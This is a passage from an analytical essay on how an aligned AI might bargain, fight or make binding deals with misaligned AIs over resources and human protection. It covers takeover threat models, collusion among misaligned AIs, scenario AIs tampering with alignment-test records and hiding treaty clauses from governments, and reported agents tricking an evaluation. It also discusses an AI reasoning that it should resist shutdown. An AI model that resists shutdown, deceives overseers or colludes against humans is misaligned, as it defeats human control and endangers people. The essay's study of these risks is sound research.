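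The model also treats every attack as a complete success or a complete failure, which suits a cyberattack on an AI better than a war on people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think disempowering humanity would look more like a conventional war. A could therefore defend itself completely and still fail to protect the people it acts for.

### Copying the rival's strategy

An AI that survives can still lose by falling behind. The strategy-stealing assumption, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2019, would let A keep up if it holds. He named it after an argument about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player in such a game cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

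Christiano's version concerns flexible influence, meaning power or wealth that can later serve almost any goal. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to shape the distant future, a group of humans of similar size could use a matching one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. If M builds solar-powered factories that build more factories, A can build them too and let people decide later what the factories should make. A can have a different goal from M, but it must be as good at gathering general-purpose resources as M is at pursuing its own project. M will also need such resources before it can carry out that project on a large scale.

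Suppose that people with aligned AIs hold 99% of all resources and a misaligned AI, M, holds 1%. The people could split into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group could copy M's strategy. Each of the hundred equal players would then end up with 1% of the total on average, so the human groups would together average 99%. If the contest has a single winner, M still has a 1% chance of taking everything. The human groups should do better than that average, since they can also work together against M.

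If the assumption held exactly, the bargaining calculations could use A's initial share of resources as its chance of winning a fight. But the argument requires the human side to hold a majority. If A has 40% of resources and M1 and M2 have 30% each, A can act as four of ten equal groups, but M1 and M2 can join forces and use methods available only to a majority.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an online essay, starts from the fact that humanity now has all the power. Assuming people don't want to give it up, they can lose it only by making a mistake. Building M and trusting it would be such a mistake. When A faces M, somebody has already made that mistake, and A can only try to match what M does with the power M has gained.

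### Where the copying could fail

Nobody has tested whether strategy-stealing works. Christiano presented it as a premise for other arguments, and he regards making it true as a goal for research. He also listed ways it could fail, most obviously that people might not solve alignment. If developers can train AIs to maximise profit or win wars but not to serve people's deeper interests, the most capable AIs will pursue simple, measurable goals, and people will have no equally capable AIs to copy their strategies with. A avoids this problem because it is aligned by definition, provided that the AIs it builds later are aligned too.

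The other failures on his list could affect A even if it is perfectly aligned. People need air, food and a mild climate, and M does not. M could also persuade people to change what they want, while M itself may be impossible to persuade. An AI that minds disaster less can take bigger risks, and misaligned AIs might combine more easily than human groups do. A might also have to give in to threats against things that only humans value.

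People also don't want to invest everything in the distant future. Suppose those whom A serves hold 40% of resources and spend half on living well now. The remaining 20% competes with the 60% that M1 and M2 invest, so A ends up with a quarter of the total. Christiano regards this as a one-time disadvantage, because whatever people do invest can then grow as fast as M's holdings. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written widely on AI risk, replied that even a one-time loss could waste much of the universe's potential value. In this example, A's share falls from 40% to 25%, a loss of about three billion galaxies. Christiano added that he was especially worried about people who hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

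Dai mainly objects that A may have to choose between obeying people and keeping up with M. Alignment researchers often want an AI to be "corrigible", meaning that it accepts people's attempts to correct it or switch it off. But people make mistakes, and some good strategies are too complicated for them to understand. If A defers to people anyway, it will do worse than an ideal strategist, and M can take advantage of each mistake. A could avoid this by overriding people, but then they would no longer be in charge.

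Christiano answered that Dai was imagining instructions that were too specific, such as an order to start a car company, which would tie A to one person's bad business idea. If the person instead told A to make money and keep them in control of it, A could use methods they could never have thought of. A would have to interpret words like "control" as the person would after careful thought, since people at M's mercy might not realise it. But A could then conclude that someone reaching for the off switch would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano thinks that a well-calibrated AI that understood people would usually be right in such cases, but people who weren't yet sure that A was aligned could hardly rely on that.

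He at least identifies what A needs, which is broad authority to gather resources in advance. A could then match most of what M does without asking about each step. But the more authority people give A, the more they lose if they were wrong about its alignment.

### Advantages on each side

Steven Veld, the lead writer of AI Futures Project's scenario, lists advantages that aligned and misaligned AIs have over each other. He thinks A has an advantage because it can tell the truth, whereas a false story eventually conflicts with some fact. This advantage is greatest when A's audience can check the facts. In the scenario, the misaligned AI tampers with its records before a test of its alignment, and human scientists find the results ambiguous. M1 and M2 could follow the evidence much better than the scientists, but they may not care whether A is honest about human interests.

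Human support is a more tangible advantage. If people work out which AIs are aligned, A gets help from those who control chip factories, power stations and armies. In Veld's scenario, the aligned AI starts out less capable than its rival and overtakes it with the help of America's greater computing power. M also depends on those factories and power stations at first, so it can't safely attack the people who run them. Both benefits shrink once AIs have robots that can build and maintain everything.

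Veld thinks M has the advantage wherever causing harm is easier than preventing it. M can attack through whichever field is worst defended, such as biology, computer security or propaganda, whereas A has to defend all of them. If four such fields each had an independent one-in-five chance of favouring attack, there would be a 59% chance that at least one did. A could threaten to retaliate, but M has no body that a virus could infect and no population for A to frighten. M may also have less to lose from a risky attack than people who hope for a place in the future, because Veld's misaligned AIs expect to become irrelevant if they simply survive.

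Misaligned AIs can also act without permission. They can break laws, lie, and sell their services to criminals, while A may have to ask a company or a government first. How much A loses by waiting depends on how fast the AIs are growing. For illustration, if A and M start equal and each can double its industry every month, a three-month wait for approval leaves M eight times as large as A, and A's share falls from a half to a ninth. People could avoid most of the delay by approving general rules beforehand. Laws and ethical limits would still bind A, and removing them would make A less worth having.

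Keeping humans alive takes work that M can skip. A can survive losing ninety-nine of a hundred sites that store copies of itself, but it cannot back up eight billion people, most of whom live in cities that depend on water, electricity and regular food deliveries. A's defence isn't complete until they are safe too, which may take far longer than protecting its own hardware. A could shorten that time by preparing early. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an online essay, argues for doing so on the grounds that starting a successful pandemic is much harder where everyone can readily get vaccines and treatments, and that security staff with the best AI tools can repair software before attackers exploit it.

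### How growth changes attack and defence

M's advantage in harmful methods would shrink if defence became easier as both sides grew. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks and found that extra investment by both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

Suppose, for example, that a system has 100 hidden flaws, and A and M are equally likely to find each one. A repairs the flaws it finds, but M can break in if it finds a single flaw that A missed.

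| Share of flaws each side finds | Average number M can exploit | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

At first, M and A mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives M more ways in. Later, A has found so many flaws that M has almost none left to exploit. In an article for War on the Rocks, Garfinkel and Dafoe explain that a defender will eventually find every flaw that anyone can find.

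A could get to this point even if M remained the better hacker, because A's safety depends on how many flaws A misses. If there are 100 flaws and A finds and repairs 99% of them, M can exploit about one on average, whether M finds 99% of the flaws or all of them. A is still quite likely to lose in that case, so two very capable AIs are not automatically safe from each other. Every new piece of software also brings new flaws.

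Defending territory works in a similar way. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good because attackers can go around it, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value. They think the same pattern may hold for defence against drone swarms but probably not against missiles. Veld's worry about the worst-defended field therefore remains, since growth could make most fields safe for A and leave one open to attack.

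*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* argues that even huge changes in technology have done little to favor either attackers or defenders in cybersecurity. Billions of people now carry powerful computers, yet attackers have not taken over the world, and no country has gained a decisive lead. This is reasonable evidence against sudden collapse when attackers and defenders improve together. It is weaker evidence about an aligned AI facing a misaligned one, because one of them could improve months before the other, and no past attacker was smarter than every human defender.

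A partial shift towards defence might not help A straight away. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they need few arms to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence requires heavy arming and the wars that break out are large. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and smaller. A and M could therefore arm more heavily as defence improves from a very low level. The benefit of shorter wars also doesn't carry over well to A, because a quick, small war could still kill the people it protects.

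### What changes once the parties spread across space

Distance makes A much harder to eliminate. M would have to reach every star system that A had settled, and each one could prepare its defence while M was still attacking others. The expansion of space would eventually cut off all contact between settlements that were far enough apart, and M could never attack them. Humans would also be safer if some lived around other stars, since no single plague or war could kill them all. Those who stayed on Earth would be as fragile as before, although feeding and sheltering them would take only a tiny fraction of A's resources.

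Methods that depend on human society, such as germs, bribes and stolen passwords, are also of little use against a settlement run entirely by copies of A. Physical weapons could remain dangerous. If M launched a projectile at 90% of the speed of light towards a settlement ten light years away, light from the launch would arrive about thirteen months before the projectile. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning would be about five weeks, and a hidden launch would give none. Defending against such projectiles looks more like missile defence than building a wall, so A couldn't rely on investment alone to keep it safe. But M would gain no resources by destroying a star system. It would have to capture and hold the system to use its resources, which is closer to a ground invasion, and heavy investment by both sides should then favour A.

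If A has to consult people on Earth, the need for permission slows it more as distance grows. A question from a settlement ten light years away takes twenty years to answer. To avoid this delay, people would have to give A's copies authority before the copies left, and the copies would have to stay aligned for a very long time without supervision. Delay matters a great deal while A and M are still claiming territory, because M can use the time to outgrow A, but it matters less once each has settled all the territory it can reach.

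The truth would be harder to establish, since A would see M's nearest settlement as it was years earlier. Human support would count for little in places that people had never reached. Neither loss would be serious if A already had secure territory, but A would have to acquire that territory first. While everyone is still on Earth, M can reach all of A's computers and people at once. A would therefore gain by delaying a final deal until it had spread out, while M would gain by attacking or making a deal before then.

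## Why agreements break and what could bind the parties

A side that expects to lose strength has a reason to attack now, even if both sides prefer a deal to a fight. Suppose the misaligned AI, M, would win a war today with probability 0.7, but the aligned AI, A, is growing faster, and in a few years M would win with probability only 0.2. A war at either time destroys a tenth of the prize and leaves the rest to the winner. Fighting today is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the prize to M and 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% to A, so both prefer any deal that gives M between 63% and 73%. Suppose they agree that M gets 68%. A few years later, fighting is worth 72% to A, so A can insist on new terms that give M at most 28%. M foresees this, so it attacks now and expects 63% rather than keeping the peace and ending up with 28% or less.

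This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both parties prefer to a fight fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. A and M agree about the odds, and neither is hiding anything. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack. German leaders in 1914 had this worry about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise later. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, though he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

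Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause an attack. If both sides are patient, the declining side attacks when the drop in its chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that survives a war, exceeds the fraction that a war destroys. In the example, the drop is 0.5 and a war destroys 0.1 of the prize, so the product is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, far more than 0.1. Any drop above about 11 percentage points would be enough.

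A could try to compensate M in advance by letting it have everything until the balance changes. M would then get 28% of the value after that. M's total would match the 63% from fighting only if about half of all the value there will ever be arises in those first few years, but almost all the value in a deal over galaxies comes later.

In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell admits that such large shifts may look implausible for states, since a declining state can spend more on its army. They are easier to imagine between AIs. In the earlier example, A lost 39 points because of the three-month wait for approval. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superhuman AI and treats the commitment problem as the most serious danger.

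### First strikes and the cost of guarding the peace

A deal can also fail when neither side is growing, if striking first gives a large enough advantage. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A and M are evenly matched and whoever attacks first wins 60% of the time. Attacking is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the prize to either of them, so a stable deal would have to give out 108%. If the attacker won only 55% of the time, attacking would be worth 49.5%, and an even split would just hold.

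People often keep bargains because they expect to deal with each other again. This doesn't help the gunslingers, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that states have often faced such an extreme case. Even in 1914, Europe's leaders had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. A and M would have no such record to reassure them.

Powell points out that two sides may also fight because guarding against each other forever would consume more resources than a single war. If A and M are equally strong and neither gains by striking first, a war is worth 45% to each. If the winner can disarm, and keeping the peace would require each side to spend more than a tenth of its half on defence, peace is worth less than 45% and both would do better to fight. A and M therefore need a way to keep the peace that uses fewer resources than permanent readiness for war.

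### When the misaligned AI grows faster

Reversing the example shows what could happen to humans. M would win a war 20% of the time today and 70% later. A could attack now and expect 72% of the resources, or wait and get at most 37%. But a war could kill the people A acts for, so A may accept a deal that gives it 77% and hope that M keeps its word. Once M is strong, it can reopen the deal and leave A with 27% to 37%.

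Humans should keep their protection for longer than they keep a large share of resources, because Earth is worth so little to M that it would demand galaxies first. But the deal protects humans only while M would lose more by fighting A than it would gain by removing them. If M could eventually defeat A with almost no losses, the deal would no longer bind it, and humans would survive and keep resources only if M preferred that.

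M might not need a war to take resources from humans. Powell describes another of Fearon's models, in which the sides bargain over territory that also gives military strength. If each small concession only slightly changes the odds of winning a war, the sides never fight. The stronger side keeps making demands, and the other side gives way each time because fighting would leave it no better off. Humans could lose the outer planets, then the Moon, then some of their sunlight, without any single demand being worth a war.

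But bargaining can break down when one concession would sharply change the odds of winning a war, as the loss of a mountain pass might. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more, and war followed. In Powell's version of the model, if war destroys a tenth of the prize, a concession must shift the odds by at least 11 percentage points for bargaining to break down. Giving up a chip factory or the first self-copying robots could shift them that much, so A would have to be especially careful about conceding either.

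The rising side can sometimes solve the problem by limiting itself. In the original example, A wants to avoid an attack that would leave it with 27%. If A slowed its growth so that M's chance of winning never fell below about 59%, it could let M keep 63% and get 37% itself. Fearon notes that European powers did something similar when, after taking territory, they let their rivals make compensating gains. This works only if M can see that A is holding back.

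### Mutual dependence

An aligned AI and a misaligned AI are less likely to attack each other if each needs the other to survive. The aligned AI might run the power stations while the misaligned one runs the chip factories. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, two misaligned AIs guard against betrayal by spreading hundreds of thousands of their copies through the same company's operations. Neither can seize power alone, so both keep cooperating.

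Veld observes that A and M would each still do best to cooperate while it is useful and take over once able. Dependence only delays the takeover, because each would have a reason to learn the other's work in secret, and working together makes that easier. In the scenario, one AI passes on so many technical insights that its partner is nearly as capable within weeks.

Humans are in the same position, since M will need them less as robots improve. A could slow this by keeping some essential skill or material to itself, though M would then have more reason to find a substitute.

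### Inspection and limits on computing power

Inspections let each side check that the other isn't gaining power too fast. Suppose the chance of winning a war is proportional to computing power, and M has 70 units to A's 30. M becomes willing to attack if it expects A to pass about 49 units. To get there, A would have to secretly increase its computing power by almost two thirds, which inspectors should have a good chance of noticing. But A could get the same advantage from better software on the same machines, and an inspector who only counts chips would miss it.

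Real inspections would probably begin with crude methods. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, governments shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, so nobody can train a new AI on them. Later, tamper-resistant devices show auditors what each server is doing. In the last stage, factories make chips that can run only the program everyone has agreed on.

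The shutdown also makes hidden computers more valuable. The scenario's governments hope to keep secret computing power below 5% of the total. With only about 10% still running legally, someone hiding 5% would have half as much as everyone else combined. Inspectors would have to look for other weapons too, and finding a small germ laboratory takes far more intrusive surveillance than finding a data centre. Veld adds that his inspection methods work only because people invested in them beforehand.

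These arrangements take a lot of resources, and the AIs in the scenario treat them as temporary. They would be even harder to maintain in space, where a report of cheating could take years to arrive and a fleet sent in response would take at least as long to get there.

### Resources held in trust

A and M could each deposit something valuable with a third party, which would return it only if they kept the deal. Each deposit must be worth more than its owner could gain by cheating. When M's chance of winning falls to 0.2, A can expect 72% from fighting, compared with its current 32%. Even if a trustee held A's entire 32% and destroyed it as soon as A attacked, A would still expect 0.72 × 0.68, or about 49%, so it would attack.

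A deposit of weapons or computers would work better, because the trustee could give them to M if A broke the deal. The deposit would have to be large enough to cut A's chance of winning from 80% to below 36%. A would then give up most of its advantage in advance, much as it would by limiting its own growth.

A far smaller deposit should be enough to protect humans. If M left a single galaxy like the Milky Way in trust, it would lose about a hundred billion times the Sun's output by breaking its promise. But it is hard to find a trustee strong enough to keep a galaxy from M and honest enough to give it back, and if only two powerful parties remain, there is no third to act as trustee. If there are three, M2 might hold the deposit for A and M1, and Powell mentions help from outsiders as one way to make a weak side's promises credible. However, M2 could also keep the deposit or split it with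 M1.

### Reading each other's code

A and M are software, so they might be able to show each other what they will do instead of promising it. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined this idea in 2004 as *program equilibrium*. Each side submits a program that reads the other's before choosing an action, and neither side could do better by submitting a different program.

Suppose an aligned AI, A, and a misaligned AI, M, each get 3 if both keep a deal and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that side gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side gets more by breaking the deal whatever the other does, so two ordinary players both break it and get 1 each. Now suppose each side instead submits a program that keeps the deal if the other program is identical to itself and breaks it otherwise. The programs match, so both sides get 3. If M submits any other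 program, A's program breaks the deal, and M gets at most 1.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program back to work from the 1980s. The program is simple but fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two such programs that would break the deal with each other because they are written in different programming languages. A and M would have different developers and different goals, so their code would be unlikely to be identical.

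*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a sturdier program, which keeps the deal if it can find a short enough proof that the other side will keep it, and otherwise breaks it. Nobody can exploit this program, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the other side will too.

Two copies of this program keep the deal when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Let X be the statement that both cooperate. The programs' code guarantees that if X has a short proof, then X is true, because each program would find the proof and cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is roughly that anyone who can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" can also prove X. A version for programs with limited time shows that if the programs may search for long enough, the proof is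 short enough for both to find, so both cooperate.

A program can also simulate its opponent and copy what the opponent does. Two such programs could simulate each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a fix in which each program has a small chance of cooperating without simulating anything. Eventually one of the simulated programs does this, and the chain of simulations ends.

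All of this depends on the programs being simple enough to analyse. If M is a huge neural network, A could read every number in it and still not know what M will do after a thousand years of growth. Nobody has a method for proving how today's networks would behave after such changes. M could also show A one program and run another, or keep a hidden copy of itself that had agreed to nothing. A would therefore have to inspect M's machines as well as its code, and would face the same difficulties as other inspectors.

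AIs can cooperate to some extent without complete openness. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that get only partial information about each other, as when one company can question another's AI but can't see inside it. They ran prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed library of programs, in which the more successful programs became more common over time. Greater transparency increased both how much cooperation could last and how much emerged. They consider this cooperation dangerous because they have in mind AIs whose developers want them to check on each other. Similarly, the openness that lets A rely on M would also let M1 rely on M2.

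*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested language models in such games. The models wrote the programs they would play with and revised them over repeated games. Some models wrote cooperative programs, some wrote programs that maximised their own payoff, and some wrote deceptive ones. The models could therefore use openness to cooperate, but being able to see the code did not stop some of them from attempting deception. The programs were also far simpler than the models that wrote them. A would need to read M itself, which is much harder than reading a strategy M has written down.

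### Merging two goals into one

A and M could merge instead of watching each other forever. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares two AIs with two companies that can either trade or merge. Trading partners have to keep bargaining and enforcing contracts. Companies that merge avoid this, but they have to manage employees with interests of their own. Dai thinks AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utilities, and then giving it everything they own. They would only have to check the new AI while they were building it, which he expects to be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

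The weighted average works well when the parties want different things. In the earlier case, where A mostly wants starlight and M mostly wants cold gas, any weight on A's utility between 10% and 90% gives A all the starlight and M all the gas, so the parties hardly need to argue about the weights.

When A and M want the same resources and value each additional unit as much as the last, this rule can't set a particular split between them. If A's utility has a weight of 65%, each galaxy adds more to the weighted average when it goes to A, so A gets all of them. At 50%, the merged AI has no reason to prefer one division to another. A and M would have to write a 65–35 split into its goals as a separate rule, or hold a lottery. If both instead have square-root utilities, the rule does work, and a weight of about 58% on A's utility gives A 65% of resources.

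Dai also considers AIs that keep their separate bodies but rewrite themselves to pursue the combined goal. They would need someone to confirm that each had made the change. He expects groups of AIs to merge in this way until only two groups are left, with no outsider to confirm the changes.

### Could AIs coordinate more cheaply than people?

Dai later argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs will probably cooperate more easily, and on a larger scale, than humans can. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that humans might live safely among far more capable robots, as pensioners do in a foreign country, because the robots would keep the same laws among themselves. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace with each other, so humans could not count on those laws for protection.

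He also sees a problem for A. If people can switch A off or change its goals, and can do the same to any AI it helps to build, M is unlikely to agree to merge with A, because that would put everything M owns under an AI that humans could rewrite. M1 and M2 would not face this problem with each other. A may therefore have to choose between staying under human control and making the most binding kind of deal.

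Some of Dai's readers doubted that AIs would have a separate part that stored their goals. In a neural network, goals could be so entangled with everything else that neither A nor M could extract them, even from itself. Dai answered that AIs with separable goals would then have the advantage of being able to merge. That is plausible if such AIs can be nearly as capable as other AIs, but nobody knows whether they can.

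Others pointed out that the parties would still have to bargain over the weights. Dai thinks enforcement is usually the greater obstacle. If a country with a 0.9 chance of winning a war agreed to a lottery with the same odds, it could still go to war after losing the lottery, which would give its rival a 0.99 chance overall of losing everything. This argument is less persuasive when risk aversion or satiable preferences leave A and M a wide range of deals to argue over.

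The most important objection for A is that deception may improve as fast as detection. An AI clever enough to prove it is trustworthy may also be able to fake the proof. Building a new AI under joint supervision makes faking harder, since both sides can watch each step. But if M understands the design better than A does, M could still hide something in it.

Some evidence already suggests that AIs can work together without anyone to enforce a bargain. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on OpenAI agents involved in an attack on the company Hugging Face in 2026. The agents cooperated to trick an evaluation, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. Unlike A and M, however, those agents shared a goal.

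Today's AIs cannot merge, and their ability to coordinate may improve only gradually. If so, A and M could be capable of destroying each other before they can make binding agreements.

### A joint successor

A joint successor is a new AI that the parties design together to enforce their deal. They don't have to merge and can keep pursuing their own goals. After agreeing on the terms, they check the AI's design and training together, then transfer weapons and computers to it until it is stronger than any of them. In the example with shifting power, M could then keep its 68% even after A became the stronger of the two, because A would have to defeat the successor to take any of it back. The fictional AI Consensus-1 in AI Futures Project's scenario works this way.

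Veld compares this to citizens who accept a powerful government so that their neighbours can't rob them. He tried two other endings, one without such an AI and one in which the AI upheld the interests of many nations, and found problems with both. He isn't sure whether that reflects something about the world or the limits of his imagination.

The handover is one weak point. In the scenario, the AIs expect to need nearly a year to make enough chips for the successor, and the balance of power could shift by far more than 11 points in that time, so inspection and limits on computing power have to hold until the successor is ready. The transfer itself also needs care, since a party that handed over its weapons before the others did would be defenceless.

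The parties also have to solve alignment to build a successor that will honour the deal. M's developers failed at this, and M could too. The scenario's AIs are fairly sure that their successor will comply, but not certain. With a 5% chance that it wants something useless to everyone, the parties would lose 5% of the prize on average, half of the 10% that war would destroy in the example. At 15%, the average loss would be greater than the loss from war. M might readily accept the 5% risk, but people who care above all about survival might find it much too high.

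### How long such an agreement could last

Human treaties often fail when governments change or people forget why they signed. An AI that enforced a treaty would not have to die, retire or hand over to a successor with different views. It could store its goals in a digital file, with exact copies in many places. If it had a thousand copies, each with an independent 1% chance of damage between checks, about ten would be damaged each time. The other 990 or so could repair them, and the damaged copies would practically never form a majority.

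A flaw that all the copies shared would be much more dangerous, since comparing them would not reveal it. The successor could also keep the agreement's exact words but misapply them. After a million years, it might have to decide whether minds running on computers, or people who had altered their bodies, still counted as the humans it had to protect.

Small yearly risks also add up over such periods. An agreement with a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in ten billion. No one has shown that any institution or machine is that reliable, so claims that an AI could enforce a deal for that long rest on theory alone.

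A deal over distant galaxies doesn't need to last forever, since the expansion of space will eventually carry most of them out of each other's reach. But gravity holds the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours together, so any forces M kept there could always reach humans on Earth. M could remove that danger by leaving the whole neighbourhood to A, at a loss of only a few billionths of all reachable resources. The deal would then have to last only until M's other territory was too far away to attack from.

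### Who checks the clause that protects humans

Each party has a reason to check the parts of the successor that serve its own interests, so M1 and M2 will each look for flaws that could leave it with fewer galaxies. Neither has any reason to point out flaws in the clause protecting humans, and they might prefer to leave them in. That leaves A to check that clause, and people would need some way to check A.

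People could test A beforehand by giving it designs with deliberate flaws and counting how many it reported. This would show whether A was skilled enough, but an AI only pretending to be aligned would report those flaws too. People could also ask several aligned AIs from different developers to examine the real design separately. That would help against carelessness, and against disloyalty in one of them, but less against a fault they had all acquired from similar training.

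The wording also matters. It should be easier to check that the successor will keep M's machines out of the solar system than to check that it will respect human interests, because the first mostly depends on where the machines are. But a narrow clause can leave gaps. For example, M could comply fully and still block sunlight from just outside the boundary.

People would probably have only one chance to find such gaps. M would not accept a successor that humans could later correct, for the same reason that it would not merge with an AI they could rewrite. Any mistake in the clause would then be permanent unless every party agreed to change it.

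Most people might not know that the clause dividing space existed. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the aligned AI reports the whole negotiation to the White House. The misaligned AIs disclose an arms treaty, but not the division of space, to the governments they advise. Those governments agree to the new AI, believing that it will enforce only the treaty, and they have no AI of their own to tell them otherwise.

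## Coalitions of misaligned AIs that leave humans out

If M1 and M2 can bind themselves to a deal, they could divide everything between themselves, leaving out A and the people it acts for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks powerful AIs would naturally behave this way. In one item of *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's revised version of a list of dangers he published in 2022, he imagines twenty superintelligent AIs with different goals living alongside humanity and predicts that they would "cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

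### The claim and its premises

Yudkowsky gives an example in which people ask one AI to design microscopic machines and another to check the design. The designer secretly wants as many staples as possible, while the checker secretly wants paperclips. People hope the checker will expose any trick, since it has no use for staples. But the designer can hide code for a new AI in the design, one that will divide the universe between staples and paperclips. A checker clever enough to find that code will approve the design, because it values half a universe of paperclips more than anything people would offer for an honest report.

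His conclusion depends on three premises. The first is that the AIs can verify one another's commitments, by reading code or by building a new AI together. The second is that humans can't take part, because they can't reason reliably about such code. The third is that a coalition gains nothing by including humans. If it did, some of the AIs would want them as partners.

Nobody has shown that AIs built from huge neural networks could verify each other. If they couldn't, they might fight instead of forming a coalition, which would not obviously be better for humans.

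Humans have something to offer at first, while they still run the chip factories and power stations. If AIs improve slowly, each generation will also develop under human laws, which somewhat supports Hanson's hope that shared laws would protect people. But even AIs that couldn't merge might manage without those laws. Each could promise never to attack anyone who can read its code and has verifiably made the same promise, which could protect other AIs but not humans.

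The online essay about a tribe between two colonial powers reaches Yudkowsky's conclusion from faster negotiation alone, without the premise about verification. A tribesman makes an offer to one power, which hints at it to gain an advantage over its rival. The rival eventually learns the whole plan and outbids the tribesman. AIs could treat human offers the same way. If people promise M1 extra computing power for reporting on M2, M1 can ask M2 for a star system in return for keeping quiet.

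Any of the misaligned AIs could bring humans into the negotiation by teaching them how to verify what an AI will do. But it would then have to share resources with one more party, and humans couldn't tell whether what it taught them was true.

One reader of the essay objected that colonial powers mostly fought each other for territory, with different tribes on each side. In North America the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot, and the reader thought the tribes' choice of allies had probably mattered. The author accepted that the powers competed but asked how often the people they colonised ended up better off. Even the Cherokee eventually lost most of their land, which suggests that a weaker party can gain time from rivalry among stronger ones, but not lasting safety.

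Another reader thought careful engineering could prevent such plots. If an AI receives each task as a short record, with no memory of earlier tasks and no sign of who sent it, it has little chance to negotiate. This might work for AIs that people still run, but M1 and M2 control their own computers.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported for the evaluation organisation METR that many but not all of the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident joined the unauthorised attack. The agents shared a goal, so this is weak evidence about AIs with different goals. Most of them were probably also copies of one model, since Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post, named an internal OpenAI model as the main one involved and attributed roughly 5% of the activity to a second model. The agents that stayed out did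 not generally refuse to join, since the great majority of those using the agents' message board at the height of the attack took part.

### When one of the AIs is aligned

If one of Yudkowsky's twenty AIs is A, humans still can't read the other AIs' code, but A can read it and negotiate for the humans. The premise that humans add nothing to a coalition also fails, provided A has some power. To leave humans out, the other AIs must now leave A out too, losing its help and risking a fight with it.

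Suppose the twenty AIs are equally strong and any eleven can defeat the other nine. A coalition of eleven could exclude A, but it could just as easily exclude any other AI. If the eleven were chosen at random, A would be among them 55% of the time.

A may be a less attractive partner than this suggests, because it might refuse plans that harm people or have to ask permission before agreeing to anything. M1 and M2 would also have to hide any plot against humans from A, because A would report it. That makes A useful as a checker. In the staples and paperclips example, the designer has nothing to offer a checker that cares about people. But people have to know which checker to believe, since a misaligned one could accuse an honest designer and argue just as convincingly.

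In another respect, A could be the most attractive partner. If A asks only for protection, M2 can ally with it and keep almost all of space, whereas M1 would want a large share. M1 could match A's offer only by accepting almost nothing. A loses this advantage if it is instructed to win as many galaxies as possible.

The reader who objected to the colonial comparison also made a more hopeful prediction. Partly aligned AIs all give human interests some weight, so they have a common aim to unite around. Misaligned AIs have no such aim and would join forces only in response. The reader compared this to the Second World War, in which the Allies had democracy in common, whereas Germany and Japan would probably have fought each other if they had won. The essay's author conceded that this argument was stronger than the one the essay set out to refute.

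The comparison also gives a reason for caution. The Soviet Union didn't share the Western Allies' commitment to democracy, and although the alliance lasted long enough to win the war, the two sides were in conflict soon afterward. Four AIs that each gave human interests a tenth of the weight in their decisions would agree on protecting Earth but might disagree about almost everything else. Misaligned AIs could try to split them by also offering to protect Earth and to give each one more of whatever else it wanted. Humans might then be safe whichever side won, but they would have little chance of getting a large share of space.

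### Power and leverage among three AIs

How easily the others can exclude A depends on the balance of power, which may not match each party's individual strength. Suppose M1 has 40 units of power, M2 has 35 and A has 25, and the stronger side always wins a fight. Then any two of them can defeat the third.

The Shapley value measures how often a party's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The three AIs could join a coalition in six orders, and in each order the second to join completes a winning pair. Each AI comes second in two of the six, so each has a Shapley value of one third, even though M1 has 60% more power than A.

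| M1 | M2 | A | Who can win | A's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | 25 | Any two together | 1/3 |
| 49 | 49 | 2 | Any two together | 1/3 |
| 60 | 25 | 15 | M1 alone | 0 |
| 75 (M1 and M2 merged) | – | 25 | The merged AI alone | 0 |

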